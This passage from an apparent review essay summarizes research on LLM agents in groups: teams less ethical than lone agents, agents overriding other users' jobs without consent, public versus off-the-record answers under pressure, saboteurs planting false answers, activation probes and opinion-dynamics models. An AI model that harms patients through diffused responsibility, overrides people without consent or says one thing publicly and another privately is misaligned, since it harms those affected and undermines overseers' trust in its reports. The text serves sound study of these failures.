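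In the same experiment, a persona's conduct depended greatly on the model playing it. The libertarian character voted against 37% of clauses when Gemini played it, 3% when Mistral did and none when Elephant Alpha did. Speaking order mattered here too. A digital rights expert spoke first in every session, only because its file came first alphabetically, and it supplied 36% of the clauses the researchers could trace to a speaker. Most other characters supplied about 15%.

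### Teams that act less safely than one agent

Models can also produce less ethical work in a team than alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared lone models with teams on ten consulting projects and two software projects in which business goals conflicted with ethical ones. Teams did better on the business goals but worse on the ethical ones. On a 7-point ethics scale based on the published principles for Anthropic's Claude models, lone Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams of the same model.

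Lone agents scored higher on ethics than teams partly because they refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect score. Excluding refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also found the gap.

When some agents declined to take part, the others stopped emailing them and passed their work to more willing agents. An agent may therefore behave the same in a team as it does alone and still have no effect on what the team does.

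Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated the causes of the gap. In one task, agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people:

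(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

In the sepsis task, the agents couldn't meet both targets and had to decide which to sacrifice. They faced the same choice in the other task, which was to build a news recommender that attracted views without spreading misinformation. The researchers compared a lone agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's safety score was. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases caught, and for news it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

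| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. So even testing a model in a team is a weak guide to how it will act in a team with a different task.

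Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who fail to help when others are present. Each programmer had to write one part of the program. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Agents sometimes called the problem someone else's job or did not mention it.

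The researchers estimated how much this mattered by comparing runs with the same behaviour. Across the five models, lone agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The gap fell to 18.4 points after accounting for whether anyone tested the program, 16.8 after adding whether anyone noticed the harm, and 3.9 after adding whether anyone tried to fix it. The three behaviours therefore account for 84% of the gap on sepsis, but only 16% on the news task, where the share was not statistically significant. Because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, the percentages don't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

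This kind of shift involves little persuasion. The programmers in the basic team couldn't message each other, so nobody argued them out of being careful. Each programmer received a piece of the work, and none was responsible for the decision the lone agent had to make. This supports the setting reading of profiles, and it means that a careful model's team can act carelessly even if the model's judgements stay the same.

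On the sepsis task, the remedies fit this account. One made a programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. Another had the manager write a safety document for everybody before dividing up the work. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the basic team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
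| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent alone | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The lead and the document together were the most reliable remedy. The document hardly changed how often teams tested the program or noticed harm, so it probably made the programmers more cautious in their own parts. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The experiments covered only Claude models, so it is unclear whether the remedies would work for other models.

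Peers can also influence conduct by setting an example. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent in a real cyberattack whose reasoning cited its peers' actions as justification for continuing. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its behaviour, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

### Agents that serve different users

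The agents in those teams shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different user and had to share a limited resource, such as a clinic's calendar. They compared these teams with a single coordinator that served all the users. Each episode covered one task, so the study can't show how agents would treat each other over days or weeks.

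In one setting, up to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget that was too small for all their computing jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Claude Sonnet 5 teams achieved 12%, compared with 32% for the coordinator. Many agents never acted, and this became more common as teams grew. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted at least once fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 82% to 25%. This looks like diffusion of responsibility again. Adding a team lead helped at every team size.

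More communication sometimes made teams less successful. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without direct messages and 69.5% with them. In many failures, agents offered urgent patients a later appointment when they should have moved a routine patient's appointment. Explicit booking instructions raised the success rate of messaging teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, though the coordinator did not receive those instructions.

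The models also differed in how they treated their peers, but the differences depended on the setting. In the computing-budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Opus 5 agents were less restrained when arranging shared meals and trips. At least one agent overrode another user's request in 72% of their episodes, about as often as with the other models (65–77%).

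Some of these failures may have happened because agents acted before reading their messages. Among episodes that ended in an order or booking, the agent that finalized the transaction had been sent the request in 94–99% but had read it in only 47–67%. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes, 45.5% succeeded without any change, and 73.1% succeeded when the system blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages.

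## What models say in public, in private and in their internal activity

When an agent switches to its peers' answer, its messages don't show whether it has accepted that answer or is only complying. Researchers can check by asking for a private reply that the peers never see, asking the question again after the discussion, or reading the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it produces each word. They have found differences with each method between what agents say in a group and what they say privately, say afterwards or represent internally, but the differences don't all run in the same direction.

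In an early study, *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo agents national personas and had them discuss international relations in groups of five. They asked each agent privately for its opinion before and after the discussion. Some agents sided with the group during the discussion but returned to their first answer afterwards, which the researchers took as a sign of conformity.

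But private answers also changed when there was little to conform to. In debates where all five agents started with the same answer, 29% of later private answers differed from it. In groups that started with a four-to-one split, the lone dissenter changed its private answer 53% of the time, and majority members changed theirs 46% of the time. After debates, 15.6% of opinions matched neither the agents' first answers nor anything said in the debate. A changed private answer is therefore weak evidence of persuasion without a comparison run in which the agent answers alone.

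### Replies off the record

*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of this problem by collecting public and private replies at the same point in the discussion. Two agents running on the same model discussed a decision for five rounds. On every turn, each agent gave an off-the-record reply, which the researchers described as confidential, and then a public one. Only the public reply went into the transcript.

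In each of the three scenarios, one agent had reason to care about the other's goodwill. A junior scientist and a senior coauthor decided whether to submit a paper before finishing every experiment, a manager and a senior leader decided whether to promote a candidate, and a policy director and the chair of an environmental coalition decided whether to endorse a climate bill with vague enforcement.

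Each scenario had five variations. One contained only the roles. Two added a past event or a prospect that gave the junior agent something to lose by disagreeing publicly. For example, the senior coauthor would soon lead the committee deciding on the junior scientist's tenure. The other two added a past event or a prospect that supported the junior agent's own position.

Across ten models, the junior agent's public and off-the-record decisions differed 2.8% of the time with roles alone, 0.5% with supportive context and 39.9% under pressure. Extra context alone evidently doesn't make the two decisions differ more often. The table shows results for seven of the models when the pressure came from a future prospect.

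| Model | Sided with the senior agent in public | Sided with the senior agent off the record | The two decisions differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.3% | 6.7% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4 | 77.3% | 6.7% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| GLM-5 | 78.7% | 25.3% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.7% | 26.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.0% | 26.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |

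Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 fit the usual pattern of compliance, in which an agent sides with the senior agent in public but not off the record. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sided with the senior agent a third of the time and gave the same answer off the record, so a model can comply without any mismatch between its public and off-the-record answers. In most of DeepSeek's mismatches, the agent disagreed with the senior agent in public but sided with it off the record.

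A model produces both its public and off-the-record replies by continuing a prompt, and the off-the-record prompt includes a promise of confidentiality. Human writing often depicts people who say one thing in a meeting and another in private, so a model could give different replies simply because that fits the scene. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the off-the-record reply as the agent's real view, and Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues don't.

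The scenarios also gave the agents much of their private views. The researchers told the manager that, on documented evidence alone, it would lean towards delaying the promotion, and told the policy director something similar about the climate bill. Only the junior scientist was given no leaning. In one version of the climate scenario, the researchers added that the director's organization had once kept its reservations private, supported the chair in public and then received a large share of the coalition's funding. An agent that voices its doubts only off the record in that version is following the organization's example quite closely.

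The comparison still shows that a model given the same information will often state a different decision when the expected reader changes. This supports the view that a model's profile depends on its setting, but it doesn't show which of the two decisions is the model's own.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) assigned private views even more directly. In each group of 20 agents, the prompts gave 16 a written objection to some norm, such as a return to the office, and told them to fit in. Depending on the model, 64–94% of these agents didn't voice opposition in the discussion. The range was still 52–92% when the prompts left out both the instruction to fit in and the suggestion that everyone else agreed. These figures count neutral statements as conformity. YS asked for private views only before the discussion, so the experiment can't show whether the agents still held the assigned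 views at the end.

In *Phantom Consensus* (2026), agents formed their own private judgements before seeing any peer responses. Ambiguous public comments could then lead agents on nine models to abandon reliable judgements and settle on outcomes the group had not privately supported. This is stronger evidence of a gap between private and public answers than studies that assign an agent its objection, although a prompt's wording can still encourage such a gap. The prompts in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), for instance, have agents fill in one line marked private and another marked public in the same reply.

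### Private change without public agreement

*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite of compliance. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and up to three of them, the saboteurs, had instructions to keep asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked the ordinary agents for their answers. Without a saboteur, 0.6% of the ordinary agents ended with the false answer. One saboteur raised this share to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%.

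With three saboteurs in the group, the ordinary agents privately gave the false answer after 51.6% of their turns but publicly endorsed it in 19.7%. In one discussion, an agent called Grace privately named Orchies as the birthplace of the painter Jan van de Cappelle, both before and after sending a message to the group. Its message only remarked on how many others had come across Amsterdam, the correct answer.

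Part of this gap may come from the format, because the agents had to give an answer when asked privately but not when writing a chat message. They could still take sides in the chat, though. Agents that privately kept the true answer rejected the false one in 61.9% of their turns, while those that privately gave the false answer endorsed it in only 34.3% of theirs.

The private question told the agents to draw on the discussion, so they may also have been just summarizing it. To check, Huang and colleagues returned to the saved transcripts and asked each agent for its own view. The agents kept 86.4% of their false answers, and the overall share of false answers fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%. The agents could also tell their own view from the group's. In 13.7% of cases, an agent reported that the group had settled on the false answer but gave the true one as its own.

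I think this is the best behavioural evidence that agents can accept a peer's answer. But every private question after the first included the last five rounds of discussion. Only 0.2% of agents gave the false answer before the discussion, so an agent restarted without the discussion text would presumably return to the true answer.

These results probably differ from the off-the-record ones because the situations differed. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues gave agents a reason to please someone and, in most cases, a private leaning. Huang and colleagues gave the ordinary agents neither and only exposed them to a repeated claim. GPT-OSS-120B was tested in both experiments. Its public and off-the-record decisions differed only 12–13% of the time under pressure, but after discussions with three saboteurs it privately gave up 80% of the facts it had known in one dataset. Tencent's Hy3 had known just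 as many and gave up 25%. Consistency between public and private replies is therefore weak evidence that a model holds an answer firmly.

### Disagreement that leaves the answer in place

An agent's stated agreement with others can also change a lot while its answer stays the same. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, groups of two or three models debated 50 survey questions under friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. Agents reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71–96% of replies under friendly instructions, compared with 10–19% under hostile ones. Yet they finished with their first choice in 92–97% of comparisons.

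The two measures concern different things. Agents reported whether they agreed with a peer's message, and an agent can object to a peer's reasons while sharing its conclusion. Many agents also had little to disagree about, since they strongly agreed with the previous speaker in 65–92% of replies even without instructions on tone.

To create real opposition, the study gave one agent secret instructions to argue against the other. The agents facing this opposition leaned towards disagreement in 76% of replies, compared with 26% in the ordinary debates, but changed their chosen option only slightly more often (7.7% versus 6.4%).

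The author also measured the probability that two open-weight models assigned to each option. Qwen3.8-27B assigned its chosen option a probability of 46% when given only the question and 93% once its own answer was in the transcript. High confidence during a debate may therefore mostly reflect anchoring on the model's own earlier answer.

Although the choices did not change, a separate measure showed that Qwen agreed somewhat less with its own earlier statement after a peer pushed back. In 46 of 55 cases, its most likely rating dropped from "completely agree" after neutral filler text to "mostly agree" after the pushback. The filler was of similar length, so the drop wasn't just an effect of reading more text. The other model, Inkling, barely changed its ratings.

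### What yielding agents still represent

A model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which produces activations. Ni and Zou read these activations with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how those at a middle layer would affect the model's eventual output. The lens then ranks the words that the model is disposed to produce.

They first tried to read the agent's original answer to multiple-choice questions, and this failed. When a coordinator ordered agents to report a particular letter, the lens ranked the agent's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases, even though the researchers knew that the reported letter wasn't the agent's own. They therefore looked for an unstated step behind the answer. In the Sagrada Família question, nobody mentions Spain, so if Spain ranks high just as the agent is about to answer "Rome", the model is still working out part of the correct answer. (Agents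 hardly ever yielded on questions about capitals, and most of the actual cases concerned birthplaces or universities.)

The lens ranks more than 128,000 pieces of text, and some will rank high by chance. The researchers therefore calculated:

retention = share of cases with the original step in the top 100 − share with an unrelated step in the top 100

The table shows how often agents yielded to three peers, and this score for those that did, when their earlier answer was visible and when it was hidden.

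| Model | Yielded, answer visible | Yielded, answer hidden | Retention, answer visible | Retention, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Like Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma and the larger Qwen model yielded more often when they couldn't see their earlier answer, but Llama yielded less often. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) notes that showing a model its own earlier answer combines the answer, its attribution to the model and any argument for it. Ni and Zou's agents gave no argument, so the effect must come from the answer, its attribution to the agent, or both, and it is hard to say which.

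All four models still represented the original step when the answer was hidden, so they could work it out again from the question without reading their earlier reply. This weakens the case for calling it dissent, because a model might represent Spain just from understanding the question. But this doesn't always happen. When a coordinator ordered agents to state the wrong answer, retention was only 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and close to zero in the other models. Those agents were only following orders, so a low score isn't evidence that a model accepts the wrong answer either.

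Ni and Zou also tested whether the retained step could still affect the answer. When they added activity associated with it to the model's activations, the original answer became the most likely one in up to 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they added an unrelated step. Adding the original step had essentially no effect in Gemma and Llama. The evidence that agents kept a usable alternative is therefore limited to the Qwen models and is weaker for the larger one.

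A trace of an abandoned answer can also remain without any social pressure. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) describes tests in which a text gives Thursday as the day of a meeting and then corrects it to Monday. Thursday still influenced the models' answers, but this does not mean that they privately favoured it.

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found what looks like complete acceptance. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read activations, to identify the correct option in multiple-choice questions. When a supposed board-certified physician gave Gemma-2-9B a wrong hint, the probes' accuracy fell below chance. The researchers conclude that the model had erased the correct answer. But the probes may largely detect the letter the model is about to give. If so, they would pick the wrong letter whenever the model switched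 to it. Ni and Zou's failed test with letters gives some reason for this caution.

### Whether a model can tell that it was right

If a model's internal activity still indicates that its first answer was correct after it gives in to its peers, a system could use that signal to block the mistake. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, saw how many peers had chosen a different option, and answered again.

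A switch is harmful exactly when the first answer was right and can be helpful only when it was wrong, so any signal that separates harmful switches from helpful ones must also show whether the first answer was right. Hu tried the model's stated confidence, the probabilities of its answers and its activations as signals.

A signal's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct first answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89 across six model families. For separating harmful switches from helpful ones, the average score was about 0.72, so a filter would put about 28% of pairs of one harmful and one helpful switch in the wrong order. A confidence threshold that stopped about 95% of harmful switches also blocked most of the helpful ones.

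Hu then altered the activations to push the models towards or away from the pattern associated with being correct. This changed how often they switched, but within the range useful in practice, harmful and helpful switches rose and fell together to within five percentage points.

Some agents that yielded may well have had the right answer available, but these signals can't reliably identify them. Ni and Zou reached a similar conclusion when copies of a model debated freely. In the first round of discussion, choosing the answer that ranked highest in the agents' activations was no more accurate than counting their stated answers (71% versus 76% for Qwen3.5-4B).

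The reasons a model writes down are even less useful. A classifier that read the models' explanations for switching scored 0.46 in Hu's test, no better than guessing. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that when a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions, its step-by-step reasoning was almost as similar across the two responses as when the answers matched. Usually only the final attribution changed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer. A persuasive explanation for a new answer is therefore poor evidence that the model has accepted that answer.

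These findings don't apply directly to political or moral stances, because there is no correct answer for the model to abandon and no unstated fact, such as Spain, for a lens to detect.

### Private answers and private beliefs

Whether any of these measures captures a "private belief" depends on how we define belief. The false answers in Huang and colleagues' experiment come close if a belief is just an answer that an agent gives consistently when no peer can see it, because most of them persisted when the question changed. But nobody has shown that these answers outlast the conversation and guide what the agent does next, which a stricter definition would require. "Private answer" is therefore a safer term, and it is also more accurate for off-the-record replies. An objection that a researcher wrote into the prompt is better called an assigned view.

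A model's activations also depend on the role it is playing, even though it doesn't compose them for an audience. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model's internal signals of what is factual shifted during a conversation about chakras. Adding a single exchange in which the model criticized its earlier replies moved the signals substantially, though not completely, back towards the correct answers. A probe's reading of what a model represents at one point in a conversation may therefore no longer hold a few turns later.

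## Mathematical models of how group opinion forms

In a group, agents read each other's answers before responding again, so a small tendency in every agent can build up over many exchanges. Because the outcome is hard to guess, researchers write a rule for how one agent updates its opinion, apply it to every agent in each round, and compare the result with real discussions.

### Three rules from the study of human groups

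Let x_i(t) be the stance of agent i in round t, and let w_ij be the weight that agent i gives to agent j. Each agent's weights add up to 1 and can include some weight on itself. In the simplest rule, which Morris DeGroot described in 1974, an agent adopts the weighted average of the stances around it:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

If all the agents can influence one another, at least indirectly, this nearly always leads to consensus. In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added an attachment to the agent's first opinion:

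x_i(t+1) = λ Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + (1 − λ) x_i(0)

Here λ is the agent's openness to others. Unless λ is 1, some disagreement usually survives. Under a third rule, bounded confidence, agents ignore anyone whose stance is too far from their own:

x_i(t+1) = average of x_j(t) over all agents j with |x_j(t) − x_i(t)| ≤ r

If r is small, the group splits into clusters that no longer affect each other. The table shows where four agents end up under each rule if they start at −1, −0.8, +0.8 and +1 and give equal weight to everyone they listen to.

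| Rule | Final stances |
|---|---|
| Averaging | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Attachment to the first opinion (λ = 0.8) | −0.2, −0.16, +0.16, +0.2 |
| Bounded confidence (r = 0.5) | −0.9, −0.9, +0.9, +0.9 |

None of these rules can move a stance outside the group's starting range, and all three keep this balanced group balanced. But many of the evenly divided groups that Fadel and colleagues studied ended with every member on the same side.

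*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) found that agents' opinions can also move outside the range of their initial opinions. Three agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, then revised their probabilities over five rounds after seeing one neighbour's answer. The probability of the correct disease often rose above every agent's initial estimate. To allow for this, the paper's model adds a pull towards a hidden anchor, an opinion that the agent tends towards regardless of what its neighbour says.

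They fitted this rule to some runs and tested it on others. On the test runs, it explained 44% of the variation in how the probabilities changed for Llama-3.1-70B, compared with about 5% for the rules without a hidden anchor. For Qwen3-32B it did no better than those rules, and for gpt-oss-20b it did worse than predicting the average change every time. Yet it had fit the original runs best for all three models, so a close fit to past discussions is weak evidence that a rule is right.

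A pull of this kind could link group discussions to a model's default profile. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, had groups of Qwen, Llama and Gemma agents post messages on contested topics. They then fitted rules with and without a pull towards an opinion b that all the agents shared:

x_i(t+1) = λ₁ Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + λ₂ x_i(0) + λ₃ b, where λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ = 1

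Including b, which depended on the model and the topic, cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%.

Even a weak pull towards b can move a group a long way. Suppose b is +0.6, and each agent gives 80% of the weight to the group's average, 10% to its own first opinion and 10% to b. A group that starts with an average of 0 will settle at an average of +0.3, halfway to b. Listening to peers doesn't dilute the pull, because the peers are also pulled towards b. This could explain why agents in Jang and colleagues' policy debates drifted from their personas towards similar positions.

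Different language models seem to follow different rules. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports that the first two rules described most of its groups well, but not those running on Mistral Large. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) fitted several rules to 20-round discussions about subsidies for electric cars. A rule based on attachment to the first opinion fitted best for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. A drift towards one shared point usually fitted better for Gemini 3.7 Flash, as did a pull towards the ends of the scale for Claude Sonnet 5.

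A rule can also attribute changes to peers who didn't cause them. When Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues surveyed the same agents over 20 rounds without discussion, the spread of Opus 5's stances fell from 0.47 to 0.14. With discussion, it fell to 0.16. Anyone who fitted a rule only to the discussions would have concluded that the agents were averaging one another's views.

Peers seemed to matter more when the researchers gave Opus 5 strongly committed personas. With these personas, every agent kept to its assigned side when there was no discussion, but only 60% did when there was. The agents without discussion only filled in the survey, so some of this difference may come from writing rather than from peers, as in Jang and colleagues' monologues.

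### How a slight lean becomes a large majority

When agents must choose between two options, A and B, a different formula is more useful. Let m be the average opinion, which is +1 if everyone supports A and −1 if everyone supports B. Suppose that every agent sees what all the others support, and that its chance of choosing A is:

P(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(Jm + h)]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. The bias h is the agent's own lean towards A, and the conformity J is the strength of its tendency to follow the majority. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's response curves had a similar shape. In a large group, the average opinion stops changing when:

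m = tanh(Jm + h)

If J = 1.5 and h = 0.05, an agent that sees no majority chooses A 52.5% of the time. A researcher would need more than 1,500 answers to distinguish this reliably from 50%. The table shows how the probability of choosing A changes as A gains or loses support.

| Agents supporting A now | Chance that the next agent chooses A |
|---|---|
| 8% | 8% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 45% | 45% |
| 50% | 52.5% |
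| 60% | 67% |
| 80% | 87% |
| 94% | 94% |

Support for A grows whenever the number on the right is larger than the one on the left and shrinks whenever it is smaller, with the tipping point at 45%. A large group that starts evenly split therefore climbs to about 94% support for A, although each agent had only a very slight preference for it. A group that starts with 40% support for A falls to about 8%, even though its members lean towards A.

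Two groups of identical agents can therefore settle on opposite opinions if they start on different sides of the tipping point, and no test of a single agent would distinguish the groups.

A stronger bias removes this possibility. With J still at 1.5, the lower state disappears once h exceeds about 0.21, which corresponds to an agent choosing A about 60% of the time when alone. The group then ends up favouring A whatever its starting split. Weak conformity also removes the possibility, because there is only one stable state when J is below 1. With J = 0.5 and h = 0.05, the group settles at about 55% A, which only slightly exaggerates the agents' individual lean.

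### Groups that stay on the side they don't favour

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models follow this formula, using nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on subjects including immigration, gun ownership, and cats versus dogs. In groups of 50, one agent at a time read a list of what all the others supported and chose a side. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and couldn't see their own last choice.

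The formula fitted almost every combination of model and opinion pair. For more than 60% of the pairs, the fitted values of J and h implied that a group of Gemma 3 27B models could get stuck on its less favoured side, compared with about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 model and 30% for GPT-5 mini.

De Marzo and colleagues tested this prediction on 20 pairs per model by starting groups with 95% of the agents on the less favoured side. The formula correctly distinguished the pairs on which groups stayed there from those on which they moved back. This is a stronger test than a good fit, because the researchers had fitted J and h to individual choices but used them to predict where whole groups would end up.

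Gemma groups that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" consistently moved to the first, but when 90% of agents started on the second, nearly all the groups stayed there. Gemma groups chose renewable energy over fossil fuels whatever the starting split. Llama 3.1 8B groups didn't get stuck this way on the gender pair, so the effect depends on both the model and the question.

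Temporary pressure can have the same result as a different starting point. De Marzo and colleagues added agents that never changed their opinion, then later removed them. On the gender pair, 35 of these agents moved 50 ordinary Gemma agents to the other opinion, and the 50 kept it after the 35 were removed. On energy, the group returned to its original position even when the researchers had added 225.

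In the worked example with J = 1.5 and h = 0.05, the 94% state disappears once the number of stubborn B supporters reaches about 12.5% of the number of ordinary agents. Seven stubborn supporters could therefore permanently tip a group of 50. De Marzo and colleagues report that fewer than 10% is enough for some pairs.

They call this outcome collective misalignment, meaning only that a group settles on the side opposite the one it would reach from an even split. The term applies regardless of which side people would consider better.

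The fitted values of J are probably too high for most real discussions, because the prompt contained almost nothing except the other agents' opinions, without reasons for them. The agents also couldn't see their own earlier choices, so those choices couldn't anchor them.

### Why group size changes the outcome

In a small group, chance can overcome a slight bias. If 20 agents in the worked example start evenly split, a single switch to B takes them to the tipping point of 45%. In a group of 1,000, 50 agents would have to switch. If J and h stay the same, larger groups should therefore follow the bias more reliably.

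J can vary, though. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) gave agents two options with no reason to prefer either, and found that the pull of the majority depends on the model's capability and the size of the group. Above a critical size, which differs between models, groups never reached agreement. In the formula, this happens when J falls below 1 and an even split becomes stable. According to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, the experiment covered ten Claude, GPT and Llama models, and no prompt told the agents to agree.

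*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a naming game in which agents meet in random pairs. Both agents pick one of two words at the same time, gaining points if the words match and losing some if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters. That memory has 1,365 possible states, and the researchers measured how likely a model was to pick each word in each state. They then used these probabilities to simulate far larger groups than they could have run directly.

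Interaction could amplify a preference, create one or reverse it. GPT-4o agents initially had no preference between "White" and "African", but their groups settled on "African" in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. Llama 3.1 agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but this preference reversed in groups of six or more.

With a fixed h, the formula can't produce a reversal in a large group that starts evenly split, because support always moves towards the side that h favours. In the naming game, an agent's lean depends on what it remembers. For example, a model might prefer one word when its memory is empty, but switch to the other after a single failed match and stay with it.

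Flint and colleagues found that Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his", although single agents of all four models started with nearly the same preferences. A model's first answer, before any encounters, can therefore be a poor guide to where a group will end up. The probabilities of its answers after different histories of encounters are more informative, and a researcher can measure them on one model alone. This supports the model reading of profiles, as long as the profile includes how a model responds to past encounters.

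The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, when Llama chose between "short" and "tall", to around 10,000, when Qwen chose between "Black" and "White". Large Llama groups often failed to agree when choosing between the words in two other pairs.

Larger groups were more predictable in the naming game but unable to agree in the 2024 experiment, probably because the agents saw different information. In the naming game, each agent remembers five encounters regardless of group size, so adding agents mostly reduces the effect of chance. In the 2024 experiment, each agent read a list of everyone's choices, and a longer list seems to influence agents less.

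### Ten thousand simulated communities

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) let agents exchange short messages with reasons, unlike the experiments with lists and word pairs. They ran over 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents on one of four small models. The agents either answered a mathematics question with two options or agreed or disagreed with a political statement, and revised their answer over eight rounds. Each agent had a persona or a particular area of mathematical knowledge, and its prompt labelled every contact as friendly or unfriendly.

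The researchers asked for each answer five times and averaged the results, which let them distinguish three regimes. In indifference, individual agents gave inconsistent answers. In polarization, they answered consistently but split into opposing camps. In consensus, they consistently gave the same answer. Communities mostly began in indifference and moved towards consensus.

El and colleagues then fitted a version of the bias-and-conformity formula, with a bias for each combination of persona and question and separate weights for friendly and unfriendly contacts. Friendly contacts had much more influence. Unfriendly contacts clearly repelled agents only for GPT-4o-mini on political statements, and in most other cases they still attracted agents slightly. This could explain why communities so rarely remained split. The fitted conformity was also strong enough to make indifference unstable,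 which matches the growth in conviction.

The researchers measured accuracy by giving equal weight to switches and non-switches, and to both answers. A rule that always predicts no change scores 50% on the next round by this measure. The fitted rule scored 75–86% on the next round and 61–77% when predicting all eight rounds from the first answers alone. Assuming that every agent keeps its first answer scored 53–65% on the eight-round prediction, so the fitted rule improved on this by only about 4 to 13 points.

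Part of the difficulty is that communities often reached different outcomes when El and colleagues ran each one four times with the same personas, question and contacts. The rule was better at predicting how common each kind of outcome would be. Its estimates were off by about 3 percentage points on average for mathematics and 5 for politics.

On mathematics questions, communities corrected a wrong majority more often than they abandoned a correct one. On political statements, the share of communities leaning right rose with three of the four models, from 75% to 96% with Gemma, from 52% to 67% with Qwen and from 30% to 37% with GPT-4o-mini. It stayed near 53% with Llama.

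Repeated asking can't explain this drift, because the agents had no memory of their earlier answers and, without messages, would have answered the original question afresh each round. El and colleagues suggest that interaction can amplify biases in the underlying models. That fits Gemma and Qwen, which already leaned right at the start, but GPT-4o-mini moved against its initial lean. Agreement drift could also contribute if more of the statements were worded from a right-wing position than from a left-wing one.

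These results are compatible with the left-of-centre scores that models usually get on questionnaires. The agents had personas based on real people, including their politics, and the researchers recorded which side a community was on, not how far it was from the centre.

### Cascades driven by popularity

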